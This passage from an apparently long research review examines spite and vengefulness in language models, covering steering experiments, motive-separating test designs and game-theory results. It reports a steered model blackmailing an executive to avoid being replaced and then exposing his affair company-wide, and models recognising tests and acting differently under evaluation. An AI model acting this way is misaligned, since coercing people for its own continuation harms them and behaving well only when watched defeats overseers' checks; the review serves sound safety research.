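| Overall score on 12 imaginary situations | 1.38 | 2.15 |
| Retaliating for a public insult | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 |
| Enjoying others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| Understanding others' emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 |
| Deceiving others | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Berg and Lulla report a very large effect size for the overall score, d = 10.62, though the score changed by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The effect size is large because d divides the change by the variation between runs, and five runs of the same model on the same questions hardly varied. Simply telling the model to be deeply Machiavellian raised the score to 4.83.

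The rise in retaliation is the most relevant result here, since none of the three features is specifically about revenge. Strengthening all three together raised the retaliation score by 1.4 points. Strengthening "acting without consequences" alone raised it by only 0.4, and neither of the other two features raised it when strengthened alone. Berg and Lulla say that the three features together also raised the overall score by more than the sum of their separate effects, but their figures don't support this. The separate increases add up to 0.85 points, slightly more than the 0.77 for all three together.

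The steered model was crueller but no more dishonest. Berg and Lulla suggest this may be because developers have trained models especially hard against deception. But in the fine-tuning study, the models trained on all three traits told an average of 1.44 selfish lies out of a possible three, up from 1.03. So some interventions may increase both cruelty and dishonesty, while others may increase only cruelty. A developer who tested only for lying could miss a model that had become vindictive.

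Some of the changes may have come from disturbing the model rather than from making it malicious. When Berg and Lulla weakened the three features instead, the model's approval of unjustified harm in moral dilemmas rose from 20% to 40%, even though weakening them should have made it kinder.

### Anger and blackmail

In the emotion study, strong steering towards anger led a model to hurt someone in a way that ruined its own position. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, including "spiteful", "vengeful" and "vindictive". For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They could then steer the model by adding this pattern, called an emotion vector, to its activity.

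In one test, the model plays an AI that handles a company's email. It reads that another system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with moderate steering towards desperation, and 0% with moderate steering towards calm.

As steering towards anger got stronger, blackmail increased and then fell. It peaked at a strength of about 0.025, measured as a fraction of the typical size of the model's internal activity. At 0.1, the model wrote "Let him BURN" and emailed the entire company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage for blackmail.

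Alex blackmailed Kyle to avoid being replaced, but exposing the affair hurt Kyle and did nothing to save Alex. The email also accused Kyle of destroying everything the company stood for, so it reads like a punishment. If Alex understood how much it was giving up, it acted out of vengefulness.

But Alex may not have understood. After reading the transcripts, Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that extreme anger seemed to disrupt the model's planning. An agent that can no longer plan may throw away an advantage without wanting anything in return. Strongly suppressing calm often had the same result, even with no anger added directly. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the steered model still planned well on tasks where it had nobody to punish.

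The experiment used an early version of the model. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that the released version rarely resorts to blackmail. This is only partly reassuring, because Sofroniew and colleagues say the released version too often recognises the scenario as a test.

Anger had milder effects when nobody was steering the model. In one conversation, a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income people spending money on a game of chance. The anger vector was active while the model considered who would be harmed, and less active once it had refused. The model represented anger at a wrong done to others but did nothing beyond refusing.

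### Models that seldom suspect malice

Language models attribute less malice to people than humans do, although one might expect the opposite if models had absorbed a dark view of people from all the revenge in their training text. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) used a story in which Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. In some versions, Dr Bauer reports this to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. In another, Dr Bauer tells nobody. They had models rate Dr Bauer's possible motives on a six-point scale and compared the ratings with those of human participants in earlier studies.

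Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, rated the intent to harm or humiliate others 0.47 to 0.97 points lower than people did. Four Claude models also gave lower ratings than people did, and so did five other models in Wu and Shi's earlier work.

Safety training might have taught models not to express such suspicions. To check this, Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula that estimates from that activity how strongly the model represents something. They trained the probe on short texts that state why someone did something. They put its readings and the model's ratings on the same scale, where 0 is the level for texts that state a wish to do one's duty and 1 is the level for texts that state a wish to harm.

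As far as this probe could tell, the model represented Dr Bauer's malice only weakly. If it had represented malice strongly but left it out of its rating, the internal reading should have been well above the rating. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud within the clinic, the internal reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02. When he reported it to the authorities, they were 0.16 and 0.01. The differences between reading and rating were too small to distinguish from chance. The probe could detect explicit malice, since the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when the story included a statement that Dr Bauer wanted to harm Dr Schmitt.

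The model's ratings of virtue matched the probe readings less closely. It rated Dr Bauer's sense of duty and concern for others well above the levels that the probes found inside the model. So at least some of its favourable rating of Dr Bauer came from how it reported its assessment.

Wu and Shi also asked Gemma to explain in its own words why an employee at an insurance company had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. In an earlier study, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on the version of the story. Gemma mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

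This is evidence against the idea that training on human text makes models generally malicious, but only weak evidence against vengefulness, which depends on a grievance. A single sentence about a grudge made Gemma predict revenge most of the time. If a model applied the same pattern to the Assistant, it might behave well until something in the conversation gave the Assistant a grudge, and tests without any grievance wouldn't detect this.

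That step from Dr Bauer to the Assistant is a guess. Wu and Shi measured what models believe about other people's motives, and a model that is slow to suspect malice might even have fewer occasions for revenge, because it would be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Aggressive children and people with paranoia tend to have the opposite bias and see hostility where there is none. Wu and Shi also looked inside only one fairly small model, and their probe might miss malice that the model represents in some other way.

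### Will the characters last?

The persona account may become less useful as developers increasingly use reinforcement learning on tasks, which could erase the personas a model learned from text. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman levels by reinforcement learning alone, without any human games to imitate. Any goals such a network has didn't come from a human character. *A Case for Model Persona Research* also grants that the account fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

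Marks and colleagues reply that modelling people already gives a network a flexible way to pursue goals, so training is more likely to adapt this ability than to build a new one. They also say that their account didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. They expect that much more post-training could leave room for goals that don't belong to any persona.

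If reinforcement learning did erase the personas learned from human text, it would erase human kindness along with human vengefulness. The AI's remaining motivations would depend on the rewards, and competition between agents can favour spite without any human examples. So this objection weakens the case that AIs inherit vengefulness from human text more than it weakens the case for worrying about spite.

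Advanced systems might also have alien characters. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network runs a simulation, and only the characters in it have goals. On the "router" view, a simple mechanism switches between personas to achieve whatever training rewarded, such as user engagement.

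If the shoggoth view is right, we could learn little about the model's goals from human stories. It might have no interest in revenge, or it might be malicious in a way that no human is. If the operating system view is right, developers can concentrate on the Assistant's character. If the router view is right, the model could act spitefully even if the usual Assistant is kind. For example, if threats had won concessions in training, the router might switch to a vengeful persona whenever a negotiation went badly. This is speculative, but testing the Assistant in friendly conversations wouldn't rule it out.

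A more basic objection is that a model can represent revenge without wanting it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same emotion vectors respond to the feelings of the user, fictional characters and the Assistant, so an active "vengeful" vector might mean only that the model is reading a story about revenge. The vectors also mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words. The researchers found no lasting emotional state in the Assistant, although the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation and react to them again.

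This shows that finding a representation of revenge in a model is weak evidence of a vengeful preference. But the steering experiments showed that these representations affect what the Assistant does, and some of the Assistant's preferences also affect text the model writes outside the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model likes, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 such messages, the version without post-training usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability.

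An AI that is only playing an avenger can still do real damage if it has access to someone's email. But if revenge is just part of the role, a new conversation or a different instruction might end it. A system that wanted revenge for its own sake would keep looking for opportunities after either change.

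## How to tell spite from deterrence, fairness and role-play

In a game that *neuralFOMO* (2025) uses to look for envy in language models, Qwen-3-30B cooperated at first, but after its opponent made an aggressive move, it gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. The paper describes this as spite, but the model could also have been trying to discourage another aggressive move. It could have disliked being behind, assumed that the point of a game is to beat the other player, or been writing the part of an angry player.

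Spite, deterrence, fairness and role-play could each explain what the model did, so researchers have to change the situation and see whether the harm continues. Macé and colleagues list developing good tests for spite as one of the problems to solve before anyone can train it away, since a crude test could lead developers to remove useful punishment too.

### Changing one condition at a time

Suppose a target has cheated the agent, has more points than the agent, will find out about any punishment and will play with the agent again. Almost any motive could then lead the agent to give up some of its own points to take some of the target's. The middle four columns of the table show whether the agent should still do so if researchers change only one of these conditions. The last column shows how much harm it should do if extra harm takes almost none of its own points.

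| Motive | They never meet again | Nobody will find out | Target did no wrong | Agent is ahead | Amount of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Only to influence others | No | No | Yes | Enough to deter |
| Enforcing a norm | Yes | Perhaps, if it follows a fixed rule | No | Yes | In proportion to the offence |
| Dislike of inequality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Until both have the same |
| Vengefulness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Enough to get even, or far more |
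| General spite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | As much as possible |
| Sadism | Yes | Yes, if it is sure the target suffers | Yes | Yes | Whatever hurts most |
| Power-seeking | Only for gain | Only for gain | Only for gain | Only for gain | Enough to remove an obstacle |
| Playing a character | As in the role | As in the role | As in the role | As in the role | As in the role |

The table leaves out how much an agent must give up to harm the target, because changing that amount mostly shows how strong a motive is, and any of these agents will stop if the amount is large enough.

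The main way to separate vengefulness from deterrence is to keep the punishment secret, as in the hidden punishments described earlier. Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, went further and separated teaching the offender a lesson from warning other people. They had 238 children aged around ten imagine a game in which one player splits ten piggy banks with another, each bank holding an unknown number of coins. The child could then pay one coin to take two from the player who had split the banks.

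In three of the four rounds, this player gave away only two piggy banks. The punishment was secret in one of these rounds, known only to the offender in another, and known only to a bystander in the third. In the remaining round, the player shared the piggy banks equally but got more coins by luck. Every round ended with 24 coins for the player who divided, 6 for the recipient and 10 for the child, so any extra punishment in the secret round compared with the lucky round must have been a response to the unfair division. The children cared about retribution, teaching the offender and warning others.

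All the children played the rounds in the same order, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. Researchers can avoid this problem more easily with language models by starting a new conversation for every round.

Punishing in secret is not by itself proof of spite. *Does suffering suffice?* suggests that people may do it out of a habit of protecting their reputation, which persists when nobody is watching. A model could pick up the same habit from texts in which punishment is nearly always public. Researchers could check for this by offering the model both open and secret punishment at different prices. A model that pays extra for secrecy is probably not trying to build a reputation for punishing, though it may be afraid of retaliation.

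Vengefulness is harder to tell apart from norm enforcement, since both depend on the target having done wrong. Researchers could let someone else impose a fair penalty first. An agent that only wants to uphold the norm then has no reason to increase the penalty, while a vengeful one might. They could also offer the agent a way to stop the target from cheating again without hurting it, and require the agent to give up as much as it would to punish.

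To separate sadism from spite, researchers could let the agent choose between secretly ruining a project the target cares about and causing the target pain without harming the project. They could also replace the target with a simple program that has goals but no feelings. When the agent is a language model, though, the target is usually just a few lines of text, and the model may represent it as such.

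### When the agent just dislikes being behind

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for people who dislike inequality. For two players, it is

U_i = m_i − e·max(m_j − m_i, 0) − g·max(m_i − m_j, 0)

where *e* is how much agent *i* minds having less than *j*, and *g* is how much it minds having more. (Economists usually write α and β for these, but α is the spite weight here.) *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical human values of 0.6 to 1.0 for *e* and 0.2 to 0.3 for *g*.

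While the agent is behind, the formula reduces to (1 + e)·m_i − e·m_j. This ranks outcomes exactly as if the agent had a spite weight of e/(1 + e), which is between 0.375 and 0.5 for typical people. So someone who only dislikes being behind will look quite spiteful in any test that puts them behind. Once the agent is ahead, the formula becomes (1 − g)·m_i + g·m_j, and the agent will give up some of its own payoff to help the other player.

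A test in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) shows how easily spite can be confused with a dislike of having less than others (*e*). The model and its partner start with 100 points each, and any points they give are doubled. The model is told that it gave 50 points and got nothing back, so it now has 50 points and its partner has 200. It can then pay 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. A model with a spite weight above 0.2 would do this, but so would a model with no spite and an *e* above 0.25, which is much less than most people have. Because the partner gave nothing back, the model might also be vengeful or might be enforcing a norm of fairness.

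Research on people has had the same problem. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, found that people punished cheats only if the cheating had left them with less than the cheat. A reply, *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, pointed out that players in the experiment fell behind only when the other player had taken something from them. People might therefore have been punishing the theft, but only when it also put them behind. The reply also reported that when people could pay a fixed price to remove as much as they liked from the other player, they most often left that player with less than they had themselves, which a dislike of inequality can't explain.

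A good test therefore needs targets that cheated and targets that didn't, with the agent ahead of some in each group and behind others. In the example with 50 and 200 points, a lottery could produce the same gap without anyone cheating. If an agent is already ahead of an innocent target, and gives up points to harm it without gaining anything from the harm, its behavior is hard to explain except as general spite, sadism or role-play.

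### Estimating the spite weight

If no other motive is present, an agent will give up *c* points to remove *h* points from another agent whenever α·*h* is greater than *c*, so each choice puts a limit on α. If the agent gives up 1 point to remove 5, its α is above 1/5. If it refuses to give up 1 point to remove 3, its α is below 1/3. Offering it the chance to remove 4 points for 1 would narrow this range, since it should accept only if its α is above 1/4.

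Now suppose the agent isn't spiteful but has a 20% chance of meeting the target again. It expects that losing 5 points would scare the target into giving it 6 points at that meeting, and that losing 3 would have no effect. Removing 5 points is then worth an average of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points to the agent, which is more than the 1 point it must give up to do so. So it gives up a point to remove 5 but not to remove 3, exactly as before. A researcher who overlooked the possible second meeting would conclude that α is between 0.2 and 0.33 when it is zero.

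Future meetings can also hide spite. If there is a 20% chance that the target will take 5 points back, an agent that harms it loses 2 points on average instead of 1. Removing 5 points is worth only 1.5 to an agent with α = 0.3, so the agent leaves the target alone and seems to have an α below 0.2.

Researchers can tell the agent that it will never meet the target again, but the agent may not believe them. Repeating the test with different probabilities of another meeting would help. If the estimate of α hardly changes, deterrence and fear of retaliation probably aren't affecting it much.

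Language models also don't always make the same choice when given the same options, so researchers have to measure how often a model pays. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a standard rule in which better options are more likely, but not certain, to be chosen. In this example, the rule sets the logarithm of the odds that the agent pays equal to k(α·h − c), where *k* measures how consistently the agent follows its preferences. If it pays 1 point to remove 5 in 70% of runs and to remove 3 in 30% of runs, the best estimates are 0.25 for α and about 3.4 for *k*.

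Their model also allows for choices that have nothing to do with preferences. To measure how common these are, a spite test could sometimes let the AI give up 1 point to remove nothing from the other player, or to give the other player 5 points. An AI that accepts every offer may simply think it is supposed to use whatever options the game provides.

### Why tests for power-seeking can miss spite

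Tests for power-seeking check whether a system acquires resources and resists being shut down. Suppose an evaluator gives two agents 10 points each and lets them play with strangers. A selfish agent keeps its 10 points. A spiteful agent with α = 0.3 gives up 1 point to remove 5 from a stranger, and doesn't resist when the evaluator switches it off. The spiteful agent looks at least as safe as the selfish one on these tests, because it ends up with fewer points and resists shutdown no more. The evaluator would notice the difference only by recording what happened to the stranger.

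A good test for power-seeking could catch a spiteful system that tries to gain power, but the evaluator would still not know that the system wanted power in order to hurt people.

### Whether different measures agree

Even a careful test may not measure what its designers intended. In the 2024 agenda, Taylor proposes checking whether different ways of measuring the same trait give similar results and, when they don't, which best predicts behaviour in new situations. Researchers should also check whether small changes in wording affect the results, and look for cases where a test gives the wrong answer.

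The simplest measure is to ask a model which outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that a model's answers can be very consistent without visibly affecting how well it works. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. Rankings based on some of these choices predicted the models' other choices 94.4% of the time.

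The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. In each prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Three AI judges compared pairs of entries without knowing the outcomes. Entries for outcomes the model ranked highly beat entries for outcomes it ranked low 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models also wrote no better when winning would save 1,000 lives than when there was no prize.

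The models wrote better when Zhou and Ackerman urged them to make an effort. Those entries won 76.8% of the time against entries written without this encouragement, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, and those entries won 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

A model that says it wants its rival to lose might therefore do nothing about it. But Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between stated preferences and effort in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to send bitcoin to various recipients, using a tool that always failed, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tried more times for recipients they said they liked. The correlation was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5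 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results may differ because sending the money would have caused the outcome directly, whereas in the writing competition the outcome was only a prize. If so, tests for spite should let a model cause the harm itself instead of offering it as a reward for good work. Researchers would also need a neutral recipient for comparison, because a model that tries less hard for someone who insulted it than for a charity might only be indifferent to that person.

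Abels and colleagues gave three open models 15 tests of concern for others, fairness and the environment, ten of them established and five of their own design. They also had the models play three games about contributing to a common good or sharing a resource. The models gave their partner's payoff roughly as much weight as their own in the tests, but gave almost all the weight to their own in the games. A model's behaviour in one game predicted its behaviour in another better than the tests did, which suggests that a spite test should resemble the situations in which it is meant to predict behaviour.

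Their formula could not have detected general spite, however, because the weight on the partner's payoff cannot go below zero. A spiteful model would probably have appeared selfish, or concerned about inequality in some way. Researchers who want to detect spite have to let that weight be negative.

### Familiar games and loaded words

Language models are trained on a lot of text about games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, and may respond to the familiar story instead of the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play the game for 50 rounds. The three larger models always cooperated when the options were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but only 36% to 52% of the time when the labels were "Circle" and "Square" and the game had a neutral description. The smallest model cooperated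 in 2% of rounds when the game was named, but in about half when the game was described neutrally with the same payoffs and the original labels.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also reports that describing the same Prisoner's Dilemma in moral terms or in terms of risk can change how much models cooperate. Words like "punish" and "penalty" could have similar effects in a test for spite. A model that removes points in a "penalty phase" may be imitating what people usually do in one. Researchers should therefore check whether it makes the same trade-off when the payoffs are new, the labels are neutral and the harm is part of an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to delete a rival's files.

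### Playing a character

Instructions to play a role can strongly affect how a model behaves in a test. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) told three chatbots to be selfish or unselfish in games about trust. These instructions affected behaviour more than the choice of chatbot or game did. Abels and colleagues moved models' apparent concern for their partner across nearly the whole scale. The average weight on the partner's payoff was 0.05 for models told to care only about themselves and 0.93 for models told to care only about their partner.

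Spite that is only part of a role should end when the instructions change. If a model keeps giving up points to hurt others after researchers tell it to maximise everyone's points, it is more likely to have a real preference for harm. Researchers could also test whether it makes the same trade-offs when given the role of a programmer, a negotiator or a forum moderator, using prompts that don't suggest a villain.

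But role-play and real preferences may not be entirely separate. If the usual Assistant is a character, as the persona account holds, even its ordinary preferences are part of a role. A model that plays a vengeful character in nearly every context would count as vengeful under Taylor's definition of a preference. Safety depends on how easily the character appears and whether it goes away again.

### From cheap tests to serious conflicts

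Models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Given one random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older models, so the problem has probably grown since the study.

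This could distort a test for spite in either direction. A vengeful model might behave well because it knows its developers are watching, and a harmless one might take another player's points because it knows the player doesn't exist. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests when asked, and a model may not consider the question unprompted. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. The paper also notes that researchers have reduced the effect of this awareness on behaviour by altering a model's internal activity.

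A model that doesn't notice the test may still behave differently when more is at stake. Taylor wants to predict what powerful AI systems would do in a serious conflict, but acknowledges that researchers can't simulate one well enough to check their predictions and may never be able to. Taylor thinks the best substitute is to check that a test predicts behaviour across as many different situations as researchers can create. Developers could also use these tests in training, but that would make them much less useful as measurements, because a model might learn to pass them without becoming less spiteful.

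Researchers can at least look for weaker spite than most games would reveal. If a test lets an agent give up 1 point to remove 5 from another player, an agent with α = 0.01 will refuse and look harmless. Yet even spite this weak could be dangerous in a system that nobody can restrain. To detect it, a test would have to offer more than 100 points of harm for each point given up. It would also have to measure the random variation in the model's choices very accurately, because such an agent would value the harm barely more than the point it gives up.

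## What language models do when they can punish or retaliate

Language models often punish unfairness when researchers give them the chance, and many stop cooperating with a partner that has just cheated them. There is much less evidence that they will give up anything to hurt someone who has done nothing wrong. Most of the experiments use games designed for people, and the most direct tests of whether a model will give something up to punish others used models released in early 2025 or earlier.

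### Punishing an unfair split

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) compared 4,068 AI agents with 1,159 people. They built the agents from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, and gave each one a persona. In every game, an allocator split 30 points with a receiver while an observer with no share in those points watched. The observer had 10 points and could give up a number set by the round, from 0 to 9, to take away everything the allocator had kept. The games were anonymous one-offs, so punishing someone could not improve the observer's reputation.

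All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, o3-mini would punish 92% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 98%. People punished more as the splits became more unequal, and less as the price of punishing rose. The models treated a split of 16 to 14 much like one of 20 to 10, and were generally less sensitive to the price than people were. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing was expensive. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, were more sensitive to the price than the other two.

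Punishment jumped sharply between 15–15 and 16–14 splits, so the models were mostly responding to unfairness. The equal splits rule out some other motives. An observer with 10 points is behind an allocator who keeps 15, so an agent that merely disliked being behind should sometimes punish equal splits too. With typical human values (*e* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.25), leaving the allocator alone is worth 6 points to the observer, and taking all 15 of the allocator's points without giving up any of its own is worth 7.5. A generally spiteful agent would also take the points.

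The experiment can't show whether the models wanted unfair allocators to suffer or were applying a rule that unfair splits deserve a penalty. Taking all 16 points from someone who had kept one more than a fair share looks punitive, but the game offered no smaller penalty. An agent that thought the allocator deserved to lose two points could only take everything or do nothing.

Liu and colleagues also asked the observers how they felt. Observers who reported less pleasant feelings tended to punish more, and this correlation was much stronger in o3-mini (−0.73) than in people (−0.19). Observers who had to report their feelings punished more than those who didn't. This effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. This is not evidence that the models felt anger, because the question may have strengthened the cue to play a person watching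 an injustice, and such people usually do something about it in stories.

How often an agent punishes can depend heavily on the role it plays. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o agents watch someone with $10 refuse to share any of it. The agents could then pay $2 to take $6 from that person. Without personas, they punished 100% of the time. Cross and colleagues then gave the agents individual backgrounds and personalities and had them think about what their partners were like. Of these agents, 64.8% punished when a later partner would find out, and 48.9% punished when the partner wouldn't.

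So reputation explains some of the punishment, but not most of it. Paying $2 in private to take $6 from someone implies a spite weight α above 1/3 towards that person, if nothing else motivated the agent. Everyone the agents could punish had been selfish, so we can't tell whether they would have punished someone generous too. An agent might also have hoped to teach the selfish person to be less selfish.

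### When models can reward as well

Models look much less harsh in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents at a time play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend a token to either give another member one token or take three away.

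People in an earlier experiment with this design gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. The ratio was 0.00 for GPT-4o, 0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.06 for Llama 3.3 and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For o3-mini, it rose from 0.22 to 0.71 to 0.88 as the model did more reasoning, although the 0.88 comes from a single run.

Part of the difference from people may come from how well the groups cooperated. No agent based on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 contributed five tokens or fewer, so these agents had hardly anyone to punish. The o1-mini groups had plenty of free riders, but most o1-mini agents avoided the group with sanctions. The experimenters also relabelled the agents in every round, which made it hard for an agent to retaliate against one that had punished it earlier. The study is therefore better evidence that models are inclined to reward than that they lack vengefulness.

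Models also seem to leave punishment to the authorities when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their society in 30 runs across three environments, and never proposed that members give up some of their own payoff to reduce another member's. They proposed many penalties, but for the simulation or an overseer to carry out. This shows who the models thought should punish, but not how severe the models would be, since an official penalty can be as harsh as a private one.

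### Punishing the wrong people

Among people, revenge probably explains much of the punishment of generous contributors. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated Herrmann and colleagues' game, in which punishment is anonymous, with six models from Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models from 2024. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The option to punish raises people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the Qwen models' contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens.

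Teo found almost no sign of revenge. At every model size, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Yet agents that contributed more received more punishment at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and less at 32 billion.

Two of the three model sizes that punished generous members already did so in the first round, before anyone had a punishment to avenge. These models may not have understood the game well. A small model might write larger numbers next to the members with larger numbers in the prompt, which would look like hostility to generous members.

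The study may also have missed some revenge, because Teo's software recorded a punishment of zero when it couldn't find a number in a model's answer. Teo argues that this has little effect on the correlations, but random zeros would weaken them.

Teo also described the same penalty to the models as a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or an assignment of "points". With the 14-billion-parameter model, contributions in the final round ranged from 5.9 tokens for "points" to 10.7 for "punishment". Harsher words didn't consistently raise or lower contributions across model sizes, so the effect of wording would be hard to correct for.

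### Forgiveness in repeated games

In 2023, Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites this as one of several studies in which language models were slow to trust again after a betrayal.

GPT-4 is several generations old, and later models differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, using neutral letters in place of words like "defect". The table shows how often some of them cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, depending on what the opponent did in the previous round.

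| Model | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and compares them to a grim trigger. The percentages cover only the next round, so they don't show that these models never forgive. An agent that always copied its opponent's last move would score 100% and 0%, yet it would cooperate again once its opponent did. GPT-4.1, which Affonso places in a more forgiving category, forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro. The frontier models played each fixed opponent only once per game, so small differences between them may be chance.

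A deeper problem with using the Prisoner's Dilemma to look for spite is that a selfish agent would retaliate just as a vengeful one would. In the version Affonso describes, an agent that expects its opponent to defect again can expect 1 point for defecting and none for cooperating.

The tenth and final round is more informative because nobody can retaliate after it. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in that round, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time. Gemini apparently cooperated in earlier rounds to keep its opponent cooperating, and it may have retaliated for the same reason, as a deterrent.

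Models also differ in how much they react to their opponents. *SODE* (2026) reports that reasoning models adjusted to how their opponents played, while models trained mainly to follow instructions hardly did. Among the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B adjusted a lot but Olmo barely did. A model that barely responds to its opponent will look forgiving in some games and hostile in others, regardless of its motivations.

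In a game between two producers, retaliation can slightly reduce an agent's own profit. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes such a game, in which the price is 15 minus the two agents' total output. The experimenters had the opponent break an informal truce by producing 5.625, and the agent responded by producing 5. Producing 4.69 would have earned the agent about 0.1 more and the opponent about 1.8 more. An agent with α = 0.11 would make the same choice. But two selfish producers who know the textbook solution would also each produce 5, so the agent may just have used that solution. When the opponent cut its output in the next round, the agent did too.

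### How the newest models treat a betrayer

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) includes the most recent models. Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models, up to GPT-6 Astra, and three Anthropic models, up to Claude Opus 5.5. Agents in two arbitrary groups first shared points for ten rounds. In one version of the experiment, Chen then scripted five rounds in which two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the others went along.

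The agent then divided ten points between one of its betrayers and an uninvolved member of the other group, and could keep some for itself. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent gave the betrayer almost nothing. On the stronger models, this was still true fifteen rounds later, even if the betrayers had apologised or returned the points they took. The agents warmed to their group again, most of all when its other members publicly reprimanded the betrayers, but they didn't warm to the betrayers themselves.

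These are lasting grudges, but they don't show that the agents wanted revenge. Refusing to give someone points takes nothing away from them and leaves more for everyone else. Chen did not let the agents give up their own points to reduce a betrayer's, and a test for a positive α would need that option. But the agents could give up 3 of their 10 points to leave the group, and when a neutral third group was available, between 92% and 100% did so on 14 of the 15 models.

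The betrayal also affected members who had taken no direct part in it. With most models, agents kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of sharing them with the rest of their group, and they didn't give the points to the other group either. This looks more like a loss of trust than an attempt to get even, but the agents may also have blamed the rest of the group for going along with the betrayal.

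### Taking sides against another group

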